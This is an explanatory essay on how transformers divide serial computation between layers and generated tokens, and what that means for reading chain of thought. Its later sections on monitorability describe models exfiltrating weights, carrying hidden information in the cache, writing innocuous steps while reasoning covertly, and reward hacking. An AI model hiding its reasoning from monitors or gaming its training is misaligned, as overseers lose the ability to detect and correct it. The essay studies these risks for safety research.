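# How transformers divide computation between layers and generated tokens, and what this means for interpretability

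## How a transformer computes across layers and tokens

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, including those in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. A transformer language model takes text and returns a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes about 400 runs.

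A transformer can compute within a single run, as the text passes through a fixed number of layers, and across runs, as each run adds a token to the text. Many models now write a long chain of thought before they answer, which often looks like a person's working on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that automated monitors read this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. How much a monitor would catch depends on how the model divides its reasoning between the text and the layers. People can read the text, but to follow the reasoning in the layers they need interpretability methods, which study the numbers inside the network.

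### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 tokens, and each token in the text fills one token position. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents the token at the start of processing.

Much interpretability research describes a transformer's computation in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every position has a residual stream, a vector that starts out as the embedding. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. That result stays available to the layers above unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

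Each layer has two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. After the top layer, a final matrix turns the output into probabilities for the next token. One run through this whole process is called a forward pass.

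A causal mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones, so a single pass over a training text can produce a prediction at every position without using the token being predicted. During generation, the mask also ensures that new tokens cannot change the results at earlier positions, so software can store those results instead of computing them again. For each layer and position, this key-value cache holds a key, which later positions match against to set their attention weights, and a value, which contains the content they copy. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025), a study of ways to shrink the cache, notes that each new token requires access to the keys and values of all the tokens before it.

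### The grid and its path rule

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. The cell (t, l) is the residual stream at position t after layer l, and (t, 0) is the embedding. Layer l computes (t, l) only from (t, l−1) and, through attention, from the cells (t', l−1) at earlier positions t'.

Every step in this grid therefore moves up one layer, either at the same position or to a later one, so a path through a forward pass has at most L steps, where L is the number of layers. A prompt of 100,000 tokens makes the grid 100,000 columns wide but adds no layers, so the limit stays the same.

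*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule as a set: among earlier positions, the cell (t, l) can draw on the cells (t', l') with t' < t and l' < l. The essay *information flow in transformers* explains that only some of the later computation in a transformer can use a given value, whereas in an ordinary program any code that runs after a value is written to memory can use it.

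Researchers rely on this rule when they do activation patching, replacing an internal value with one from another run and observing the output. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, did this with short family stories that stop before the last word, such as one that ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". After they swap the state at one cell, their formula recomputes only the cells in higher layers at the same position or a later one.

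The number of layers is an upper limit on the number of sequential steps in a single forward pass, so a model with 34 layers may use far fewer than 34 steps. Curth and colleagues found limited evidence that some larger pretrained models reach a plausible answer in fewer layers when the chain of family relations is short. They also cite work by Csordás and others in which the upper half of the layers added much less to the residual stream than the lower half.

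### What generation adds

When a transformer generates text, it also feeds the token produced at the top layer of one position into the bottom layer of the next. This is the only way a standard transformer can pass information from a higher layer to a lower one.

The grid shows a model with 4 layers, a prompt of two tokens, and three generated tokens, A, B and C. The number in each cell is the length of the longest chain of layer steps that ends there.

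| | Position 1 (prompt) | Position 2 (prompt) | Position 3 (token A) | Position 4 (token B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampled at the top | none | A | B | C |
| Layer 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Token C comes at the end of a chain of 12 steps, three tokens times four layers. In general, n generated tokens allow up to n × L serial steps. The computation reaches this maximum only if each token carries forward a result that the next column needs. A token that would have been the same whatever the model had computed adds a column without advancing the computation.

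If a user had typed A and B as part of the prompt, the model would compute the same values in all sixteen cells, but the longest chain would be 4, because A and B would no longer come from the model's earlier computation.

The rule allows information to move from (2, 1) to (3, 2) to (4, 3). At position 3, attention in layer 2 reads layer 1's output from position 2, and at position 4, layer 3 reads the result. Information cannot move directly from (2, 3) to (3, 2), because layer 2 has no access to layer 3's output, even though that output already exists by the time layer 2 processes position 3. The information has to go up to (2, 4), out as token A, in again at (3, 0), and up two layers to (3, 2). Only as much of it gets through as the choice of a single token can convey. A diagram in Korbak and colleagues marks two cells related in this way, between which information can flow only through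 the chain of thought.

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that lower layers at later positions cannot access an intermediate result that emerges high in the stack, so if they need it, they must recompute it or fail. Developers accept this restriction because it removes dependence between cells in the same layer, which lets the hardware process all positions of a text at once during training. Wang and colleagues observe that the restriction has no benefit during generation, where tokens arrive one at a time anyway. Some researchers have built models that pass internal state from higher layers back to lower ones.

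### Two channels between positions

Tirosh and colleagues describe the two routes by which one position can affect a later one. Attention carries the state at position i after layer l to layer l+1 at a later position j. In token feedback, the top-layer state at position i is converted to a probability distribution, and a token is sampled from it and embedded at position i+1.

The token is readable, and every layer can work on it because it enters at the first layer. The cache consists of vectors that nobody can read directly. Each entry is computed from one layer's output, and only the layers above that one can use it. Wang and colleagues call such results "depth-frozen". The top layer's output never enters the cache because there is no layer above to use it.

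A model can therefore carry intermediate results forward without writing them down, and experiments have detected this. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that summarize blocks of their own reasoning and then attend to the summaries while a mask hides the blocks. The researchers put a five-digit passcode into the text and trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the digits from the keys and values stored at the summary tokens. Although the summary text was unrelated to the passcode, the probe got 60–70% of the digits right at the summary that had direct access to the passcode, compared with 10% for guessing. At later positions, where the mask hid the passcode, it got 26.7% right for Qwen3-8B and 23.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B, while control runs stayed at chance.

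A probe shows that the digits are recoverable from the cache, but not that the model uses them. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) comes closer to testing use, with a cache that keeps only the most recent positions. Models received a code in the prompt and generated text until the code's own entries had dropped out of the cache. Some models could still produce the code, so later positions must have stored it in their own entries while it was in reach. The study does not locate the information in the cache or claim that models use this route reliably. The path rule also limits the route, because each move to a later position takes a layer. Without help from the written tokens, information can cross at most about L windows.

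*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) seems to take the opposite view. It describes the tokens as the only thing that persists from one forward pass to the next, and the cache as a shortcut, because the model could rebuild it exactly from the text. This is correct for a model that keeps its full text, because the text and the network's weights together determine the value of every cell. But a person reading the text doesn't run the network, so they see none of those values. In the two experiments above, even the model could not rebuild the cache from the remaining text, because the software had dropped part of the text but kept later cache entries that depended on it. *MEMENTO* gives this as the reason that continuing with the old cache works better than restarting from the written summaries.

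Levy and colleagues compare a transformer in the ordinary case to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word before each loss. The board holds enough for the person to continue, but an observer who reads it misses the mental arithmetic done within each interval. The observer may also misread what is written. For example, a person computing the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten from each number when reading it back. Calling tokens readable therefore assumes that the model uses words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly do, because they learned from human text, but do not consider this guaranteed.

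### How much each channel could carry

The 8-billion-parameter model in *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Choosing one token from that vocabulary conveys at most about 17 bits, since 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072, and fewer when some tokens are more likely than others. At sixteen bits per number, the residual stream vector can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many as the token conveys. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller vector and gets a ratio of about 2,700.

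The cache can hold even more. The same Ministral model has 34 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. If each head handles 128 numbers (4,096 divided by the model's 32 query heads), then each position adds 2,048 numbers to each layer's cache, which comes to about 1.1 million bits across all layers.

These figures are upper limits that assume every pattern of bits means something different, and no network comes near that. The layers also have to share the capacity. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) attempts to measure the actual content by compressing the internal states of a small Llama model into binary codes and computing the entropy of those codes, a measure of how much they vary.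 Entropy rose as the preceding text got longer and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers than in shallow ones. Part of that plateau may come from the compressor itself, and even a perfect measurement of content would not show how much of it later layers use.

The 17 bits that a token can carry can be enough. The carry digit in a long addition needs fewer than four bits, and a name or a partial sum fits into a few tokens. By the nominal figures, a chain of thought of 4,000 tokens can convey as much as one full vector. The limit matters most when the information is hard to state briefly, such as a set of half-explored alternatives.

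### Serial and parallel work

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. One person has to do them one after another, but four people can finish in three rounds. Each person adds one pair of numbers, then two people each add a pair of the results, and then one person adds the last two. Both methods take the same number of additions, but the serial depth, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, drops from seven to three.

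A forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel but little in series. In the Ministral model, a prompt of 1,000 tokens fills 34,000 cells, one for each layer at each token, and the longest chain through them has 34 steps. Generating 1,000 tokens also takes 34,000 cells, but a single chain can run through all of them. A longer prompt, or padding with no content, helps with tasks that split into independent parts. For a serial task, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back, unless the whole chain fits into the layers.

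It is often hard to tell how many sequential steps a task needs. Following eight links through a table, where each entry names the next, seems to take eight steps. But a network could first work out where two links lead from every entry, then four, then eight, finishing in three rounds but doing much more work in total. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) accounts for such shortcuts by defining a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Assuming standard conjectures, theorists have shown that for some tasks no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length.

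Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a layer is a coarse unit for counting sequential steps, because it contains multiplications, sums and normalizations that take several steps in a row. They calculate that one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T elementary operations in a row, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps to a bound of more than 11,000.

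Suppose token C in the worked grid answers a two-part question, and the model had to settle the first part before the second. The model may have written the result of the first part in A or B, where anyone can read it. It may instead have computed the result at position 4, in the lower layers, immediately before using it. Or it may have computed the result at position 2, while still processing the prompt, and passed it on through the cache. In that case, someone who inspects only the last column will see the result arrive but not where it came from. The written text could be identical in the last two cases, so reading it may not be enough to tell which part of the grid one has to inspect to explain the answer.

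## What has been proved about layers and generated tokens

Theorists have proved many results about what a transformer could compute with ideally chosen weights. They treat layers and generated tokens as two resources and ask how much of each a task needs as the input gets longer. The earlier example of following eight links (or pointers) through a table illustrates most of the ideas.

### Following eight pointers

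Suppose a prompt lists 14 numbered entries, and each entry after the first points to an earlier one. The task is to find the entry reached by following eight pointers in sequence, starting from entry 14. The prompt supplies only the one-pointer column of the table below.

| Entry | Prompt: 1 pointer | After round 1: 2 pointers | After round 2: 4 pointers | After round 3: 8 pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
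| 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | – |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | – | – |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | – |
| 11 | 10 | 8 | 5 | – |
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 14 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 2 |

A model that writes a chain of thought can produce the tokens 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2 one at a time. At each step, attention at the newest position finds the matching entry in the prompt and copies that entry's pointer, which becomes the next token. The same few layers are enough for a chain of any length.

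The layers can also find the answer before the model writes anything. In round 1, each entry uses attention to copy the pointer of the entry it points to. Entry 14 points to 12 and entry 12 points to 11, so the position of entry 14 now holds 11, which is two pointers away. Round 2 repeats the operation on the new values. Entry 14 holds 11 and entry 11 holds 8, so entry 14 gets 8. In round 3, entry 14 gets the answer, 2, from entry 8. A dash marks a chain that ended at entry 1. Every pointer leads backward, so the causal mask allows every lookup.

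For 1,024 pointers, the written solution would take 1,024 tokens, while the doubling solution would take ten rounds. But in the example, doubling makes 14 lookups in each of three rounds, and only seven of those 42 lookups contribute to the answer.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, proved that a causally masked transformer can follow k pointers in log₂ k + 2 layers, which is five layers for eight pointers. The network doesn't have to get wider as k grows. In their version of the task, repeated tokens in a string act as the pointers. They also proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k generated tokens for the same task, unless it is very wide.

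A model can mix the two methods. If its layers have room for only two rounds of doubling, it can jump four pointers per token and write only 8 and 2. In this task, each extra round halves the number of tokens the model writes. Sanford and colleagues proved their minimum only for one-layer models, and left the comparison for deeper models with a chain of thought to future work.

The two solutions give the same answer, but the evidence of how the model reached it is in different places. If the model writes out every stop, an investigator can read the route in the text and test it by editing a stop. For example, changing the written 10 to 9 should make the model continue with 6, 3 and 1. There is little to find inside the network, since each column contains a single lookup.

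If the model follows the pointers by doubling, the generated text contains only the 2. An investigator who reads the residual stream at entry 14 from the bottom layer to the top would find 12, 11, 8 and 2. The stops at 10, 7, 5 and 4 never appear there, because other positions handle them. Round 1 joins the eight pointers into pairs at entries 14, 11, 8 and 5, round 2 joins the pairs at entries 14 and 8, and round 3 joins the two halves at entry 14. To explain the answer, the investigator has to examine those four entries after round 1, entries 14 and 8 after round 2, and entry 14 after round 3. Someone who expected the stops to appear one after another in successive layers could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't following pointers.

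Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on their task and found attention patterns that closely matched the intermediate results of the doubling construction, so someone who knows what to look for can see the doubling in a trained model.

### Circuits and complexity classes

To get results about whole classes of tasks, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network without loops, made of gates that each compute a simple function of bits, such as AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and study how size and depth grow with n.

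A complexity class is the set of all problems that can be solved within a given limit on computing resources. A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Budget | A problem it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth stays the same for every n. Gates can take any number of inputs, and majority gates output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. | Deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
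| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log n, with at most two inputs per gate | Tracking the order of five cups through n shuffles |
| L | A computer with about log n bits of working memory, enough to remember a few places in the input | Following n pointers |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess correctly | Deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
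| P | A computer that runs for a polynomial number of steps | Solving a system of linear equations |

Each class in the table contains the one above it. Most theorists believe that each is also larger than the one above, but nobody has proved this for any of them. Even TC0 and P could turn out to be equal, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Theorists have proved, however, that AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, is strictly smaller than TC0.

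The cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if fixed-depth circuits could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

### The limit on a single forward pass

Several groups have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the proofs build a small circuit for each part of a layer and stack these circuits in the order of the layers. Attention averages over n positions, which majority gates can do at a depth that doesn't depend on n. The number of layers doesn't depend on n either, so the whole stack has constant depth.

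The result depends on how precisely the network stores numbers. The usual assumption is log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would then need about 17 bits, enough to give each position its own number. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with constant precision, which rounds after every addition, stays within AC0. On long enough inputs, it therefore can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

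Constant precision is closer to how people run these models. Li and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, which could read up to 4,096 tokens and used a 16-bit format that can't represent the number 257. The model therefore couldn't spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens. Most later theory still assumes log precision, partly because constant precision makes different kinds of transformer look equally weak.

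### What generated tokens add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a fixed-depth transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it may generate before answering.

If that number grows in proportion to n, the model can track the cups by writing their current order after each shuffle. More generally, it can recognize every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize in one pass from left to right. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary computer needs at most roughly n² steps to compute anything a transformer can compute with this many tokens.

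With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, the model simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each generated token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the model adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's current location, then uses attention to find what the machine wrote the last time it was there. The construction needs a slightly unusual transformer, in which attention skips the current position and splits evenly between the best matches, and each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input.

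A logarithmic number of tokens adds almost no computational power. The 2023 paper showed that such transformers stay within L, and Li and colleagues then tightened this to TC0. Their argument is that there are few possible short chains. If the model in the pointer example writes three entry numbers, there are 14³ = 2,744 possible chains. A wide circuit can check all of them at once, testing whether each token is what the model would have written after the tokens before it, and keep the only chain that passes. With about log n tokens, the number of candidates is still polynomial, so the circuit stays within its size limit. A real model couldn't necessarily drop its short chain, because the circuit that replaces the chain is a different and much wider network.

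Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can simulate any circuit by writing one token for each gate. Take a circuit with inputs x₁ and x₂, in which gate 3 computes NOT x₁ and gate 4 computes x₂ AND gate 3. On the input 0, 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. Each position vector contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input bits, the feed-forward step applies the gate, and the model writes the result.

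Each result returns to the bottom layer as a token, so the next gate can use the same layers, and a fixed number of layers can simulate a circuit of any depth. The method generates a token for every gate, including gates that could have run at the same time. It also needs a different transformer for each input length, because the position vectors encode the circuit's wiring. The generated text records the whole computation, but a reader without the wiring would see only a string of 0s and 1s.

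Fewer results address the smallest number of tokens that a task needs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Bavandpour and others on transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one position. These models need a number of tokens proportional to n to find a median, to multiply, or to tell whether the number of 1s is odd. The last result depends heavily on the kind of attention, because a transformer that can average over positions with log precision can count the 1s without writing any tokens.

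A long chain doesn't prove that the computation was long either. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) separates three reasons a chain may need to be long. The model may have to commit to choices in a certain order because each one restricts the next, even when every choice is a simple lookup. It may need more serial computation than its layers provide. Or it may spend tokens on housekeeping, such as summarizing its progress or backing out of a dead end.

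### What extra layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can recognize every regular language, including the one for the cups, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The method resembles pointer doubling. The layers combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n shuffles (the brackets mean rounding up).

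A transformer with a logarithmic number of layers can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another. Each entry in the pointer table leads to only one other entry, but a point in a graph can have many outgoing connections, so the network has to keep track of every pair of points. In each round, it checks whether each pair can be connected through some halfway point, using the paths it has already found. This doubles the length of the paths it can detect. Each round takes two layers, and the network needs another 18 layers of overhead.

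If TC0 is smaller than NC1, about log n extra layers can solve problems that about log n extra tokens can't. An extra layer applies to all positions at once, while an extra token adds one short message. But most theorists believe that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution. If they are right, a logarithmic number of layers can't solve those problems, although a polynomial number of tokens can.

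These formulas also show what an ordinary model with a fixed number of layers could do on shorter inputs. With 32 layers, the construction handles 64 shuffles. The paper's introduction gives 107 because it omits the rounding up. Those 32 layers can also decide connectivity for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers can do so for graphs of up to about 2.1 billion.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the construction needs a separate token position for every combination of two endpoints and a halfway stop. That is over two million extra positions for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points, so the number of positions would limit the model long before the number of layers did.

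### What padding adds

Padding tokens, also called filler or pause tokens, give a transformer extra positions to compute in. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even with a polynomial amount of padding. The same is true if the network is made wider instead. Padding, like a longer prompt, adds positions without lengthening the longest path of computation through the network.

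Padding can still help when a task needs more positions for parallel work. Suppose some pointers in the table pointed to later entries. The causal mask would stop an entry from reading a later one, so doubling at the entries themselves would fail. Three blocks of 14 filler tokens after the table would fix this, because each block could hold the results of one round and read the previous block's results. The model would still need enough layers for three rounds, however many filler tokens it had.

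Trained models sometimes do better on a task with filler tokens, which is compatible with the theorem. The improvement suggests that the task had parts the model could work on in parallel.

### Chain of thought compared with latent thought

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) studies two designs for latent thought, in which a model passes vectors instead of tokens back to its lower layers. The first design uses the last vector from the top layer as the input at the next position. The second, a looped transformer, runs the whole sequence through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token.

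Xu and Sato describe a task as a graph of small computations that feed into one another. A chain of thought can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the size of the graph. Latent thought can compute all the nodes at the same depth at once, so the number of iterations grows only with the depth of the graph. The pointer example takes eight tokens with a chain of thought and three rounds with latent thought.

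They then made the comparison exact, using the classes TCᵏ, whose circuits can have a depth of about (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ iterations, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, if the network can get wider as n grows. A chain of thought with the same number of tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof cuts the chain into blocks of about log n tokens and replaces each block with a fixed-depth circuit, which is possible because such a short block has few possible texts.

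That argument fails for latent thought because a wide vector has too many possible values to try. The proven advantage therefore comes from how much information each iteration carries back, as well as from the extra passes through the layers.

Counting one loop iteration as equal to one token favours the loop, because each iteration reprocesses the entire sequence. Xu and Sato defend the comparison on grounds of speed. When a model generates a token, the hardware spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the loop's extra arithmetic may add little time, even though the loop does much more computation in total.

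Small trained models differed in the direction the theory predicts. On a version of the cup problem with 64 shuffles, a looped transformer got every answer right with six iterations but did no better than chance with four. The models with a chain of thought needed 32 tokens and failed with 16. With 32 tokens, the layers must have combined two shuffles per token on average.

One advantage of chain of thought over latent thought is randomness. When a model samples a token, it makes a random choice that it can read back. By trying random cases, it can estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, involves no random choices until the model writes its output. They prove that chain of thought can approximate some counts that latent thought can't, if randomized methods are more powerful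 than deterministic ones for this kind of problem. A looped model that received random numbers with its input would presumably not have this weakness.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems about what a transformer can't do concern a fixed model and inputs that keep getting longer, so they don't establish what the model can do at any particular length. Following eight pointers takes only five layers, so an investigator can't use a theorem to determine whether a 34-layer model followed them in its layers or in the text it generated.

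Many of the limits also rest on unproved conjectures. Under the stated assumptions, a fixed-depth transformer has been proved to stay within TC0 in one pass, but the conclusion that it can't track the cups also requires TC0 to be smaller than NC1, which is unproved. Sanford and colleagues' claim that following k pointers needs about log k layers depends on another conjecture about how many rounds of messages a network of computers needs to distinguish one large ring from two smaller ones.

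According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and others proved in 2024, without assuming any conjecture, that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if it is too narrow for the length of its prompt. The theorem applies when H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the prompt length in tokens. For the Ministral model with 16-bit numbers, the left side is 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536. Even if that model had only one layer, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, and each additional layer multiplies that exponent by 16.

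The positive results also rely on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers with enough tokens can solve every problem in P lets the precision grow with the length of the text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. On very long inputs, the numbers that mark positions start to repeat, and some attention weights become so small that they are rounded to zero.

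These constructions all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this in their 2025 paper by training transformers on 100 million sequences of a cup problem. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. Doubling the width helped far less, letting the network handle only about seven more shuffles. These were the best results from several training runs on a single artificial task, so they show that training can find an efficient parallel method, but not that large language models learn one from ordinary text.

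Most of the limits are also worst-case results. They rule out a model that is right on every input, but not one that is right on nearly all of them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach. For a cup problem with 60 possible answers, it gives the ceiling on long inputs as 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Circuits in NC1 can solve this problem, so the figure can hold for TC0 circuits only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

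He and colleagues prove that replacing a model's chain of thought with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's content, reduces accuracy to the ceiling or below. Training can't prevent this, because the limit applies to every set of weights. They also prove that a fixed-depth circuit can't produce a convincing imitation of the chain. If a model is right 95% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 20%, the chains from any such circuit must differ from the model's own by at least 0.75, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

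On long serial tasks, the theorems can show that the generated tokens carry part of the computation, even if the model writes them in a private code like the disguised Catalan numbers described earlier.

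## Counting the serial steps that leave no text

None of these theorems gives the number of serial steps a particular model can take between one token and the next. Anyone who plans to rely on the written chain of thought needs that number, or at least an upper bound on it, because a model that can take enough steps between tokens doesn't have to write its reasoning down.

### Why long reasoning should show up in the text

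Korbak and colleagues argue that the most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, probably require planning and extended reasoning. Such reasoning needs working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later steps. By the path rule, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as that memory when the reasoning takes enough serial steps, and people can normally read the chain of thought.

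The argument depends on all of these claims. Some harmful acts take little reasoning, especially where companies already trust AI systems with important work. The claim about memory holds for standard transformers but not for every design. The post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* discusses models that loop through their layers and share one cache between loops. In these models, long reasoning could run through the cache while the tokens are only filler. Even a model that has to write something could write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating part inside its layers. Korbak and colleagues accept this possibility and recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

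Counts of serial steps also separate the need to think out loud from the habit. A 34-layer model that follows eight pointers may write out all eight stops even though five layers could find the answer. Training could remove that habit without making the model worse at the task, perhaps through a penalty on long answers or because the model learns that a monitor reads its text. Training is less likely to remove a need, because a model that stopped writing would also stop solving the problem. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their training scored them. Deciding to cheat probably takes few steps, so they may not have needed to write this, and Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this openness comes from need.

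Whether a model needs to write depends on how much its layers can do unaided, and "long enough" puts no number on that.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a unit for it. They treat the whole process of answering as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each generated token and wires that carry each copy's output token to the later copies. A gate in this circuit may do one of two things:

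- combine two numbers with an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one, where the grouping of a long series doesn't change the result;
- apply a function to a single number, provided that the function consists of pieces that a power series can describe. The exponential qualifies, and so does ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each gate counts as one step. Someone then marks certain gates as readable. The prompt and the answer always count as readable, and in a standard model so does every generated token. Each readable gate is a function of the readable gates that feed into it, and that function has a depth:

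Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The opaque serial depth is the largest of these values anywhere in the computation. In the four-layer grid from earlier, the chain that ends at token C is 12 layer steps long. Its longest unreadable stretch is 4 steps if tokens A and B are both readable, and 12 if neither is.

Taking the minimum over circuits makes the measure independent of how programmers wrote the network or what they called a layer. The size of the circuits may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because without a limit a giant lookup table could replace a long computation with a shallow one. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use upper bounds. The depth of any such circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum.

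Their algorithm starts at a readable gate and works backward. At each operation, it adds the operation's own depth to the largest depth among its inputs, and it stops whenever it reaches another readable gate. An operation that combines n numbers counts as ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, so the earlier sum of eight numbers counts as three.

The paper's example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second hidden layer takes 4 steps: it multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step). The output takes 3 steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

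The true depth of this network is 1. A ReLU network with one input and one output computes a piecewise linear function, and the definition allows any such function as a single gate. A language model can't be reduced to one gate in this way, because no single gate can take in the thousands of numbers that enter the model. But nobody knows how far the bound on a language model's depth exceeds its true depth.

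### Values for ordinary transformers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and wrote a calculator that gets a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. These are the results at each model's full context length, about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
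| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator's result is about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts, such as adding a constant as part of a sum already under way.

In the 1B model, 22 of the layers let each position attend only to the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The four layers with full attention take 181 each. Looking up the input token and producing the output takes another 48, so the total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Normalization, which only rescales vectors to a standard size, accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in each layer with limited attention.

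The general bound for standard transformers is O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width of the residual stream. The logarithms come from sums, because every layer adds up products across the width of a vector and attention also adds up contributions from all the tokens. Widening a model therefore adds very little to the bound. The 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high, and nearly all of that increase comes from its extra layers.

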